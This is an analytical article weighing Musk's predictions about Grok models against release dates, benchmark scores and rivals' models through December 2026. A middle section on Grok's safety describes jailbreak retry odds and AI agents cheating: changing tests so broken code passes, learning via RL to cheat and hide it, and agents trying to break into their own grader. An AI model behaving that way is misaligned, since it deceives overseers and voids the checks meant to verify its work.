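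Amodei hasn't specified a rule precisely enough to place it in the table. His November essay proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, pacing, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little human help. The speed limit would probably help SpaceX, because the leaders gain more from AI's help with research. SpaceX could also keep building data centres during a slowdown, and its rivals would have moved less far ahead by the time its cluster of 440,000 Rubin chips, due in mid-2027, arrived.

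Self-interest may therefore explain Musk's support, but it is a weak explanation because Altman and Amodei, who lead the field and would gain from different versions of the proposal, supported it too. Musk may also be sincerely worried about the technology. His three words are too vague to show which kind of slowdown he meant.

### How safe is Grok?

SpaceX can act on Amodei's concerns while continuing to compete, by making Grok safer and letting outsiders check its safety. The company published some of its own safety results when it launched Grok 4.7.

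SpaceXAI said that it had built Grok 4.7 with an entirely new set of safeguards, and that no model it had tested was better at refusing dangerous requests or resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. On HackerBench, the company's own test, Grok let through 3.3% of risky "dual-use" cybersecurity prompts, whose answers could help either an attacker or a defender. A typical prompt of this kind asks for a program that searches a network for weak points, which could be useful to a thief or to a company's security staff.

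A rate of 3.3% is about one prompt in 30. That would stop most casual misuse, but a determined attacker can reword a request and try again. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, 20 attempts would give the attacker roughly even odds of getting at least one answer:

1 − 0.967²⁰ ≈ 0.49

Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse the next. But an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than this.

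A safeguard that refused every request would score 0%, so the figure means little without the rate at which Grok blocks legitimate work. SpaceXAI said this happened rarely but gave no number. It also designed the test and could have trained Grok on similar prompts. Its other result, a top score of 62.4% on a biosafety benchmark, is somewhat better evidence because LatchBio wrote the benchmark. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, described both tests as measures of how well a model blocks malicious requests. A top score of 62.4% suggests every model in the comparison still had a good deal of room to improve.

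SpaceXAI also limits some of Grok's hacking abilities to invited cybersecurity partners. OpenAI does much the same with Astra's strongest hacking skills.

The results on HackerBench and LatchBio's benchmark concern users who ask for something harmful. They don't cover how the model behaves during a legitimate task. For instance, an agent asked to repair a program might change the test so that the broken program passes. A filter that blocks dangerous requests doesn't prevent this kind of cheating, because the request was legitimate.

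Reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat. If the grader accepts fake repairs as well as real ones, the training makes both more likely. SpaceXAI relied heavily on this kind of training for Grok 4.7, so the quality of its graders matters a lot. Its launch announcement gives no figure for how often the model cheats.

Cheating also resembles the behaviour that led Amodei to write his essay, since the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to break into their own grader. Musk expects SpaceX to have a much more capable model within months. If the company achieves this by training longer with graders that a model can fool, the new model could learn to cheat and to hide it.

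## How accurate were Musk's earlier predictions about Grok?

Musk had been making public forecasts about Grok and its rivals for more than two years before his 24 September posts. They included release dates, claims that Grok was already the best, and predictions about which company would win. Nineteen of them are old enough to check, and only two were clearly correct. That count understates the accuracy of his release dates, because three of the misses concern one long-delayed model. Grok models typically arrive about a month late.

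### How late are Grok models?

The table lists release dates that Musk or his team gave before the September prediction. Where they gave a range, the deadline is the end of the range.

| Date of forecast | What was due | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Grok 3 | End of 2024 | 17 February 2025, 48 days late |
| 9 July 2025 | A coding model | End of August 2025 | 28 August 2025, on time |
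| 7 August 2025 | Grok 5 | End of 2025 | Not released |
| 14 November 2025 | Grok 5 | End of March 2026 | Not released |
| By June 2026 | Grok 5 | End of June 2026 | Not released |
| 1 May 2026 | Grok 4.4 | 22 May 2026 | Apparently skipped |
| 1 May 2026 | Grok 4.5 | 5 June 2026 | 8 July, 33 days late |
| 25 May 2026 | Grok 4.5 | 15 June 2026 | 8 July, 23 days late |
| 28 June 2026 | A new model trained from scratch every month | Monthly to December 2026 | Releases in July, August and September, then a gap |
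| 28 July 2026 | Grok 4.6 | About 7 August 2026 | 12 August, 5 days late |
| By 12 September 2026 | Grok 4.7 | 12 September 2026 | 21 September, 9 days late |
| 4 August 2026 | Grok 5 | End of 2026 | Not yet due |

Of the 11 forecasts that have come due, only the one about the coding model was right. Musk and his team promised that model at the launch of Grok 4, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025), and xAI released it as Grok Code Fast 1. The table leaves out promises too vague to check, such as a "multimodal agent" in September 2025.

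The length of each delay is more informative than a hit rate, which counts a model that is five days late the same as one that is a year late. Measured from each model's first deadline in the table, the delays are zero for the coding model, 5 days for Grok 4.6, 9 for Grok 4.7, 33 for Grok 4.5 and 48 for Grok 3. Grok 5 and Grok 4.4 haven't arrived at all. The median delay for the seven models is therefore 33 days, however late Grok 5 turns out to be.

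Delays are common at other AI companies too. TMTPost's *AI Giants Delay Release of Next-Generation Models* (2025) noted that Anthropic and Google were behind schedule when Grok 3 missed its release date.

Grok 4.5 was late partly because a model needs a lot of work after pretraining. MindStudio's *xAI's Grok Roadmap* (2026) gave Musk's schedule as of 1 May. The model had finished its main training run by 25 May, and Basenor's *Grok V9-Medium (1.5T) Finishes Training, Release in 2-3 Weeks* relayed the new forecast that it would be released in two to three weeks. But SpaceX and Tesla were still testing it privately in late June, according to Prokerala's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). The work after the main training run took more than six weeks.

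In the same week as those tests, Musk promised a new model every month. SpaceX nearly kept that pace for a while, with summer releases 35 and 40 days apart, though it is unclear whether Grok 4.6 was a new model trained from scratch. SpaceX had fallen behind by the end of October, and Grok 4.8 was still in beta testing in early December.

Musk's least accurate predictions about Grok concern the release date of Grok 5. On 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI announced GPT-5, he wrote that Grok 5 would be out before the end of the year, according to TipRanks. In November he told an investment conference that it would come in the first quarter of 2026. Basenor's *Grok's Roadmap* mentions a second-quarter window that was also missed. On SpaceX's earnings call on 4 August 2026, Musk said Grok 5 would arrive by the end of 2026, according to Anna's *What Is Grok 5?* (2026). He therefore still expected a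 wait of up to five months, as he had a year earlier.

One reason may be that the project kept growing. According to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), Musk described a model with six trillion parameters in November 2025, twice the size of Grok 4. By April 2026 his company was training two versions, with six trillion and ten trillion parameters, and in August he added 25 years of SpaceX's data to the plan. These changes could make Grok 5 better, but they also made the earlier date less relevant.

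SpaceX's recent short-range forecasts have been much better. *Elon Musk says Grok 4.6 is weeks away* (Mullick, 2026) reported a forecast of about 7 August for Grok 4.6, which was wrong by only five days. Grok 4.7 was nine days late for a sensible reason. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026), reinforcement learning had probably penalised long answers too heavily, so the model gave up on hard tasks too early and didn't check its work carefully.

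A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose the grader awards one point for a solved task and subtracts 0.4 points for every 100,000 tokens the model writes. The model needs 100,000 tokens to attempt a certain hard task and succeeds 30% of the time. Its average score for trying is:

0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1

Giving up immediately scores about zero, so training teaches the model to give up. With a penalty of 0.1, trying scores 0.2 on average, which makes it the better choice. The finished Grok 4.7 wrote more than twice as many tokens per task as Grok 4.6, which would make sense if SpaceXAI had reduced the penalty. Customers were probably better off waiting nine days for the repair.

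### Had Grok already been the best?

Musk has also said several times that Grok was already ahead. These claims have no deadline, so they are best compared with independent scores from the time.

| Date | Claim | Evidence from the time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July 2025 | Grok 4 is the smartest AI in the world | First on the Intelligence Index | Supported |
| August 2025 | Grok 4 Heavy is smarter than GPT-5 | Ordinary Grok 4 ahead on one puzzle test | Unproven |
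| 14 November 2025 | Grok is still the smartest AI | Grok 4 about seven points below Epoch AI's trend line | Probably wrong |
| 12 August 2026 | Grok 4.6 is "objectively #1" on intelligence, speed and cost combined | Two points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index | Not supported |

One of the four claims was well supported. Grok 4 was slightly ahead of the best models from Google and OpenAI on the Intelligence Index, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'*. It also led the publicly available models on both versions of ARC-AGI, a test of general reasoning. The foundation that runs ARC-AGI had checked Grok 4 on questions that xAI couldn't see, so the evidence didn't come only from xAI. Epoch AI's index puts Grok 4 just below the record, but the difference is small enough that Musk's claim was fair.

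Musk still exaggerated Grok 4's abilities. Axios noted that he first called it smarter than almost all graduate students, said a few minutes later that it had reached PhD level in everything, and a minute after that said it was better than PhD level.

The lead didn't last long. OpenAI released GPT-5 four weeks later, and Musk replied that Grok 4 Heavy, which has several agents work on a problem and compare answers, had been smarter two weeks earlier than GPT-5 was at release. Deccan Chronicle's *Grok 4 Is Smarter Than GPT-5* reported that he cited the newer version of ARC-AGI, on which the ordinary Grok 4 ranked above GPT-5. That result supports his claim, but it comes from only one test.

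Musk's claim in November had less support. He said at the investment conference that, to the best of his knowledge, Grok was "still the smartest AI", according to a transcript published by The Singju Post. Epoch AI's trend line had passed Grok 4's score 1.7 months before that model came out. By November, four months after its release, Grok 4 was almost six months, or about seven points, behind the line. Grok 4 Heavy was better than the ordinary model that Epoch AI scored, so the true gap may have been smaller. Grok models briefly beat Gemini and ChatGPT on some important tests late that year, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, before Google's Gemini 3 overtook them.

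The August 2026 claim is harder to judge because it combines three measures. Terzo (2026), in *SpaceX Just Unveiled Grok 4.6*, quoted Musk as calling Grok 4.6 "objectively #1 when considering intelligence, speed & cost." On intelligence alone he was wrong, because it was two points behind Claude Opus 5. Grok's token prices were at least 60% lower than Opus 5's, so many customers could reasonably prefer it, depending on how much they value the two points. There is no objective way to weigh intelligence against price, and Musk didn't propose a way to do it.

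Terzo also quoted the investor Gavin Baker, who called Grok 4.6 "Pareto dominant" over Fable 5, meaning at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Fable 5 scored one point higher, so this wasn't strictly true, but a one-point difference hardly matters to most buyers. Baker's comparison with one expensive rival is easier to defend than Musk's claim to first place overall.

Musk seems to have been less confident in private, judging by his remark to Cursor's staff that month that xAI had fallen behind.

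His more modest comparisons have been more accurate. In June he wrote that early tests put Grok 4.5 close to Claude Opus and perhaps ahead of it, and at the launch he called it "an Opus-class model", Axios reported. Artificial Analysis then ranked it the best model from any company except Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026), he said in mid-September that Grok 4.7 would be roughly equal to Opus 5, which by then was no longer Anthropic's best model. The 24 September claim of a match also compares classes of model, which counts slightly in its favour. But Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.7 were nearly finished when he described them, while the model in the September forecast was months away.

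### Who did Musk think would win?

| Date | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | OpenAI will fail without Musk | None | Wrong |
| July 2024 | xAI will have the most powerful AI by every metric | December 2024 | Missed |
| September 2025 | Anthropic has no chance of winning | None | Withdrawn in July 2026 |
| 14 November 2025 | Grok 5 will be the smartest AI on every metric | End of March 2026 | Missed |
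| March 2026 | xAI will catch up with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | End of 2026 | Not yet due |
| March 2026 | xAI will then leave them far behind | None | Open |
| June 2026 | A Chinese company will match Fable 5 | End of March 2027 | Not yet due |

None of Musk's four settled forecasts about rank came true. The evidence that he made the oldest one is weak, because it comes from a court filing against him. In it, OpenAI (2025) alleged that when he left, he declared the company would fail without him.

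The closest precedent for the prediction that SpaceX will lead is Musk's July 2024 forecast that his company would have the world's most powerful AI within about five months. The company missed that deadline. Grok 3 was a strong model when it arrived in February 2025. Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap* found it roughly as good as OpenAI's best and called this remarkable for a team that had started about a year earlier, but judged OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to be ahead in training models efficiently. Musk's company first took the lead on the Intelligence Index with Grok 4, almost a year after the forecast. That was about twice as long as he had predicted, and the lead was brief.

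In November 2025 Musk predicted that Grok 5 would be the smartest AI "by a significant margin on every metric, without exception," though he added that he might be wrong. SpaceX hasn't released Grok 5, so the forecast failed on timing. Nobody outside the company knows yet whether he was right about the model's quality.

Musk reversed his view of Anthropic within ten months. In September 2025 he wrote that Anthropic had never had any chance of winning. In February 2026, when Anthropic announced a $380 billion valuation, he called it "misanthropic", according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). He also called it evil and said it hated Western civilisation. He then met its senior leaders, said he was impressed, and on 6 May leased Colossus 1 to the company.

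By then his forecast was close to failing. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Anthropic's Fable 5 nearly five points ahead of any other company's best model. On 9 July, the Washington Examiner reported that Musk had written, "I was clearly wrong about Anthropic." He said the company was obviously the current leader and that he expected it to have a successor to Mythos ready soon.

Musk had commercial reasons to be polite to such a large customer. Analysts interviewed in *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) thought the original deal had more to do with SpaceX's coming share sale than with his opinion of the company. His admission was still correct, and few chief executives say so plainly that a competitor is ahead. His original forecast is more worrying. He had ruled out something he accepted as fact ten months later, so listeners should allow for a fair chance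 that he is also wrong about what will happen.

Musk's March 2026 forecast has come closest to being right. He said that xAI would catch up within the year and then get so far ahead that people would need the James Webb Space Telescope to see who was second. In August, Artificial Analysis ranked his company level with OpenAI and behind only Anthropic, so for a few weeks it had caught up with two of its three rivals. By the time of his September posts, Astra and Fable 5.1 had raised the level it had to match.

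### Self-driving cars, Mars and reusable rockets

Musk has made similar mistakes outside his AI company. In October 2016 he expected a Tesla to drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but none did. In 2019 he was confident that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began a small paid service in Austin in June 2025, with a safety monitor in each car. By November 2026 it was running driverless cars in several cities in Texas and Florida. In 2017 he set SpaceX a goal of landing cargo ships on Mars in 2022 and sending people in 2024, and neither happened.

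Musk's predictions about Tesla are also more accurate over short periods. In June 2025 he predicted that a car would drive itself from the factory to a customer's house by 28 June, and one did.

In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) says that Musk habitually repeats forecasts with later dates. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would probably be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. On 31 August 2026 he wrote that AI would be able to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Both times, Marcus offered to bet him a million dollars and got no reply. Marcus is right that the first forecast failed, but that failure counts less against the second because AI was far more capable by the time Musk made it.

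Marcus also argues that Musk always errs in the direction that helps his share price. That fits most of the forecasts in the tables, but "always" is too strong. Musk gave Grok 5 only about a 10% chance of reaching artificial general intelligence, and he conceded that Anthropic was in the lead within a month of SpaceX going public.

The strongest case for taking Musk seriously is that he has been late before and still beaten his competitors. SpaceX first tried to recover a Falcon 9 booster in 2010 and didn't land one until December 2015. Jeff Bezos's company Blue Origin first landed an orbital booster almost ten years later, in November 2025.

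Musk's AI company has also had real successes. Its engineers built Colossus 1 in 122 days, and Grok 4.6 scored 23 points higher on the Intelligence Index than Grok 4.3 had in the spring. The company's missed dates alone would not have suggested that Grok would improve so much by summer.

The comparison with reusable rockets is flattering, though, because SpaceX had few serious competitors in landing boosters and could still be first while running five years behind its own plans. In AI, each rival may release another model during a five-month delay. Building Colossus 1 quickly also didn't keep Grok in the lead.

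### What does a record of delay imply for a conditional forecast?

Delay has a limited effect on the claim that SpaceX will match Astra and September's Fable 5.1, because those two models don't improve while SpaceX is late. Adding the median delay of 33 days to Musk's deadline gives 26 January 2027.

That may be too generous, because longer projects tend to have longer delays. The ratio of actual to forecast wait, which allows for this, is about 1.3 for Grok 3, 1.5 for Grok 4.6 and 1.9 for the May forecast of Grok 4.5. If Musk's three months stretch by the same factors, SpaceX would match its rivals between about 20 January and mid-March. Grok 5's ratio has already passed 3.3, so SpaceX could take even longer.

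A delay matters more for the leading claim because rivals keep improving in the meantime. The most favourable projection from Epoch AI's scores put SpaceX 0.3 points ahead on 24 March 2027. If the model with that score came out 33 days late, the frontier would have gained:

14 × 33 ÷ 365 ≈ 1.3 points

SpaceX would then be one point behind on the day it released the model, whereas an on-time release would put it narrowly ahead. A delay of that length is normal for the company.

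Musk's record also gives a rough starting estimate for forecasts about rank. Zero successes out of four doesn't mean that the chance is zero. A common correction for small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

(0 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2) ≈ 17%

There are only four cases. Two of them had no deadline, and one comes from an opponent's lawyers. The figure is worth adjusting, up or down, as soon as there is better evidence about SpaceX's models. It also applies to the forecast that SpaceX will lead by March, leaving out Musk's condition about acceleration.

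His earlier forecasts about rank had no such condition. He may have become more careful, and after missing several dates he is right to name what could go wrong. But the condition also covers the most common way his forecasts fail, which is that a model comes out late. Suppose a new Grok gains three points on Epoch AI's index and comes out 46 days after the previous version. SpaceX is then improving at about 24 points a year. If the same model is 33 days late, the rate falls to about 14, no faster than the frontier, and the acceleration has disappeared. A late model could therefore keep SpaceX out of first place and also let Musk say that his condition was never met.

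## Has SpaceX released a model that matches GPT-6 or Claude Fable?

By 6 December 2026, SpaceX had not released a model that matched GPT-6 or Claude Fable. Grok 4.7 was still SpaceX's newest text model 76 days after launch. Musk's timetable for the next Grok had slipped by weeks, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both released stronger models in the meantime.

### The roadmap from September

On 14 September, ten days before his prediction, Musk described on X the models that would follow Grok 4.7. 凤凰网 reported that Grok 4.8 would have 2.5 trillion parameters and that SpaceXAI was training it with entirely new software written in C++. Musk expected pretraining to finish that week and reinforcement learning (RL) to start. 凤凰网 also reported his replies to other users, in which he compared the coming models with those of his rivals.

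| Model | What Musk expected in mid-September | State on 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | Roughly equal to Claude Opus 5, with image handling still to fix | Released 21 September |
| Grok 4.8 | Clearly better than Grok 4.7 | In beta testing |
| Grok 4.9 | Perhaps level with GPT-6 Astra or Fable | Not released |
| Grok 5 | Perhaps better than everything then available | Not released |

When a user asked how close Grok 4.8 would be to artificial general intelligence, Musk answered that Grok 5 would be the model to reach it.

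So when Musk forecast a model of the class of Fable or GPT-6, he was probably thinking of Grok 4.9. The dates fit. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 about 44 days after it finished the main training run, and the next two models followed at intervals of 35 and 40 days. If Grok 4.8 had finished pretraining on 20 September and kept to the same pace, the schedule would have been:

- Grok 4.8 on about 3 November
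- Grok 4.9 between about 8 and 13 December

Both dates for Grok 4.9 fall within Musk's window of 24 November to 24 December. His forecast was therefore reasonable given SpaceX's plans, provided nothing went wrong with Grok 4.8.

Musk's earlier description of Grok 5 implies that Grok 4, released in July 2025, had about three trillion parameters. Grok 4.8 would be smaller than that, so any large improvement would have to come mostly from better data, better methods and longer training rather than greater size.

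### What happened to Grok 4.8?

On 10 November Musk said that Grok 4.8 had entered RL, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). He had expected this stage to begin during a week that ended 51 days earlier. SpaceXAI may have started RL some days before he mentioned it, or started in September and had to begin again, but either way the model was well behind his plan.

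Musk called Grok 4.8 a major departure from Grok 4.7 and said its test scores were rising as training went on. He also said the model did not impress him in its current state. That remark doesn't count heavily against the model, which had only just entered reinforcement learning and could still improve a great deal. But in September he had expected to have a much more finished model by then.

Musk planned to give some users of Grok Bot, SpaceX's AI agent, access to Grok 4.8 later that week, followed by one or two weeks of polishing (Schock, 2026, *Grok 4.8*). That implied a general release by about the end of November. On 29 November, Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026) described the model as reportedly still in beta testing, with no public price, benchmark result or release date. SpaceX made smaller changes that month, adding Slack and email features to Grok Bot and cutting the price of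 some tools for agents by up to half.

A rumour then put the date at 9 December. It came from an X user who posted a teaser image, which the website TestingCatalog described as having a large, pale "9" in one corner. The user took the 9 to mean 9 December, but it could stand for something else. SpaceX had not confirmed the date when Schock wrote on 6 December, and he found no independent source for it.

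It is also unclear which version of Grok 4.8 the testers are using, because several variants apparently share the name. In early October, Musk said that an especially fast one would answer most requests to Grok Bot, because most of them are simple. Releasing that variant would not show that SpaceX had caught up with Astra. To show that, SpaceX would need a version that does well on long and difficult tasks.

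### Why did SpaceXAI rewrite its software?

Musk gave the software rewrite as one reason for the delay. SpaceXAI replaced JAX and SGLang, two widely used tools, with its own C and C++ systems for reinforcement learning and inference (running a model to produce answers).

JAX is a free library from Google for numerical computing. Engineers write the model's calculations in Python, which is easy to read but slow to run. JAX then calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the result, and the training algorithm uses this information to adjust the parameters. JAX also helps translate the calculations into fast instructions for the chips and divide them among thousands of chips.

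SGLang is a free program for running trained AI models. It groups requests that arrive at about the same time so the model can process them together, which uses the chips more fully. If many requests start with the same long passage, it can store the model's computations for that passage and reuse them.

RL needs both kinds of software. In each round, the inference system produces the model's attempts, and the training system then sends back updated parameters. For a model with 2.5 trillion parameters at two bytes each, that is five terabytes sent to every running copy. If either system is slow, the chips that depend on it have to wait.

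A rewrite is slow because the new software has to be correct as well as fast, and RL is unusually sensitive to small errors. Many RL algorithms compare the probability that the model gave a token when it wrote it with the probability that the training system calculates for the same token. Two programs that round numbers differently will disagree slightly. Suppose they differ by 0.1% on each token, always in the same direction, and the model writes 10,000 tokens. For the whole answer, the difference grows to a factor of:

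1.001¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 22,000

Most of these errors cancel out, and engineers limit the effect of the rest. But a persistent error can spoil training while every part of the system seems to work. Users of JAX and SGLang have spent years finding such faults, and SpaceXAI's engineers now have to find the ones in their own code.

The old arrangement had this problem too, because JAX and SGLang are separate programs that do arithmetic differently. If SpaceXAI built its training and inference systems together, it could make their results match more closely, fit the software to its own chips, and leave out features it doesn't need. But the speed gain is probably modest. JAX already turns the heaviest arithmetic into fast chip instructions, so moving from Python to C++ mainly saves time between calculations.

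As an invented example, suppose the rewrite delayed Grok 4.8 by six weeks and shortens the work on each later model from ten weeks to eight. SpaceX would need three more models, or 24 weeks, to recover the lost time. Counting from 10 November, that is late April 2027, a month after Musk's deadline for taking first place. SpaceX could shorten the wait by working on several models at once. Still, the rewrite looks more useful for the huge training cluster that SpaceX plans to switch on in mid-2027 than for either of Musk's September forecasts.

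SpaceXAI also made extensive changes to the examples it uses for supervised fine-tuning. These examples shape the habits the model has when RL starts. If many show an assistant stopping at the first plausible answer, the model will rarely check its work, and RL can't reward a habit the model hardly ever shows. Better examples can therefore help a lot. But after changing them, engineers have to repeat the fine-tuning and any RL already done on top of it, which may account for some of the lost weeks.

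### "Not as good" as Opus 5.5

Also on 10 November, someone asked Musk how Grok 4.8 would compare with Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's newest Opus model. He replied that Grok 4.8 was "not as good" and called Opus 5.5 "a masterpiece", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). He predicted that Grok 5 could overtake Opus 5.5 within months.

This admission doesn't quite settle whether SpaceX will match GPT-6. Opus 5.5 was only one point ahead of Astra when Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of its Intelligence Index in October, so Grok 4.8 could be slightly worse than Opus 5.5 and still as good as Astra. But in September Musk had also ranked Grok 4.8 below Astra and expected only Grok 4.9 to match it. A chief executive has reason to describe a nearly finished model generously to support the share price, so Musk's two unflattering comparisons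 deserve more weight than his flattering ones.

Musk also said that SpaceX was not optimising Grok 4.8 for benchmarks. That can be a sensible policy, because a company can raise a model's scores without making it more useful. But it also gives him an excuse if the scores are poor, and SpaceX did advertise Grok 4.6's benchmark scores.

In August, Musk said SpaceX would release Grok 5 by the end of 2026. That deadline had not passed on 6 December, although he had missed several earlier ones. "Within months" could mean December or the following spring. If Grok 5 came out before Christmas and beat Opus 5.5, it would probably match Astra as well, and Grok 4.9's delay wouldn't matter. This seems unlikely, because SpaceX still planned to release two smaller models before Grok 5 and had not yet released the first.

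### What OpenAI and Anthropic released in the meantime

The X user who taunted Musk in September was right about Musk's rivals within eight weeks. By 17 November, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The scores below are from version 5 of the Intelligence Index, and most of them come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

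| Model | Available by | Score | Points ahead of Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 17 November | At least 62 | At least 25 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 62 | 25 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October | 60 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27 October | 59 | 22 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November | 57 | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 57 | 20 |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September | About 37 | |

The score for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from its five-point gain over GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 scored 58 in October, so a one-point difference means little.

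OpenAI and Anthropic also have the two best models on other tests, but the order varies. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first, though it reports that the model is bad at software engineering. It describes Fable 5.2 as smart but expensive. GDPx has 206 tasks in fields where the best models should be worth the most money, including chip and hardware design, so SpaceX's engineering data should help a future Grok more on GDPx than on the Intelligence Index.

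Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are the top two models on Epoch AI's index. Yet *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none reached the standard the organisation expects of its employees. That weakens Musk's toaster argument, at least for research, because customers with work like Epoch AI's would still benefit from a more intelligent model than any on sale.

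The new releases also made it less valuable to match GPT-6 late. GPT-6.2 Sol has the same index score as GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. Astra cost $6.24 per task on version 5, so Sol costs roughly:

0.15 × $6.24 ≈ $0.94

Grok 4.7 cost $7.77 per task at its highest setting. To undercut OpenAI at the performance level of September's Astra, a new Grok would have to cost about an eighth of that.

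SpaceX has also lost its price advantage for text that a model rereads, which probably makes up most of Grok's bill on long jobs. This text costs $0.40 per million tokens with GPT-6.2 Astra and $0.50 with Grok, although Grok still costs much less for new text.

### The verdict on 6 December

If SpaceX has to match the models that were on sale in September, it had 18 days left and no model on sale that matched them. A new Grok would have to score about 57 points on version 5 of the index to equal Astra, 20 more than Grok 4.7 scored. Grok 4.7 gained only about six points over Grok 4.6. Grok 4.5 gained 16 points over Grok 4.3 after SpaceXAI added Cursor's data, though on an earlier and easier version of the index.

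Fable may be slightly easier to match. Fable 5.1 was not among the top three when version 5 came out, and the third-place model scored 55 points, so Fable 5.1 presumably scored no higher. It is also easier to match on Epoch AI's index, according to Lee. But a new Grok would still have to score nearly eight points more than Grok 4.6 to reach it, a bigger gain than SpaceX made from April to August.

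On a strict reading of his roadmap, Musk is very unlikely to succeed by 24 December, because the model he thought might match Astra was Grok 4.9. If Grok 4.8 comes out on 9 December and Grok 4.9 follows after SpaceX's shortest gap between releases this year, Grok 4.9 will arrive around 13 January. But Musk wrote only that SpaceX would "have" such a model, so he could still claim to be right if an unfinished Grok 4.9 had good internal results.

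If SpaceX has to match the best Fable and GPT-6 models on sale in December, it is further from doing so than when Musk spoke, because it now needs at least 62 points instead of 57. Anthropic or OpenAI could also release another model before Christmas.

If Grok 4.8 comes out on 9 December, Artificial Analysis could publish a score for it two weeks before Musk's deadline, as it published scores for Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra on the days those models came out.
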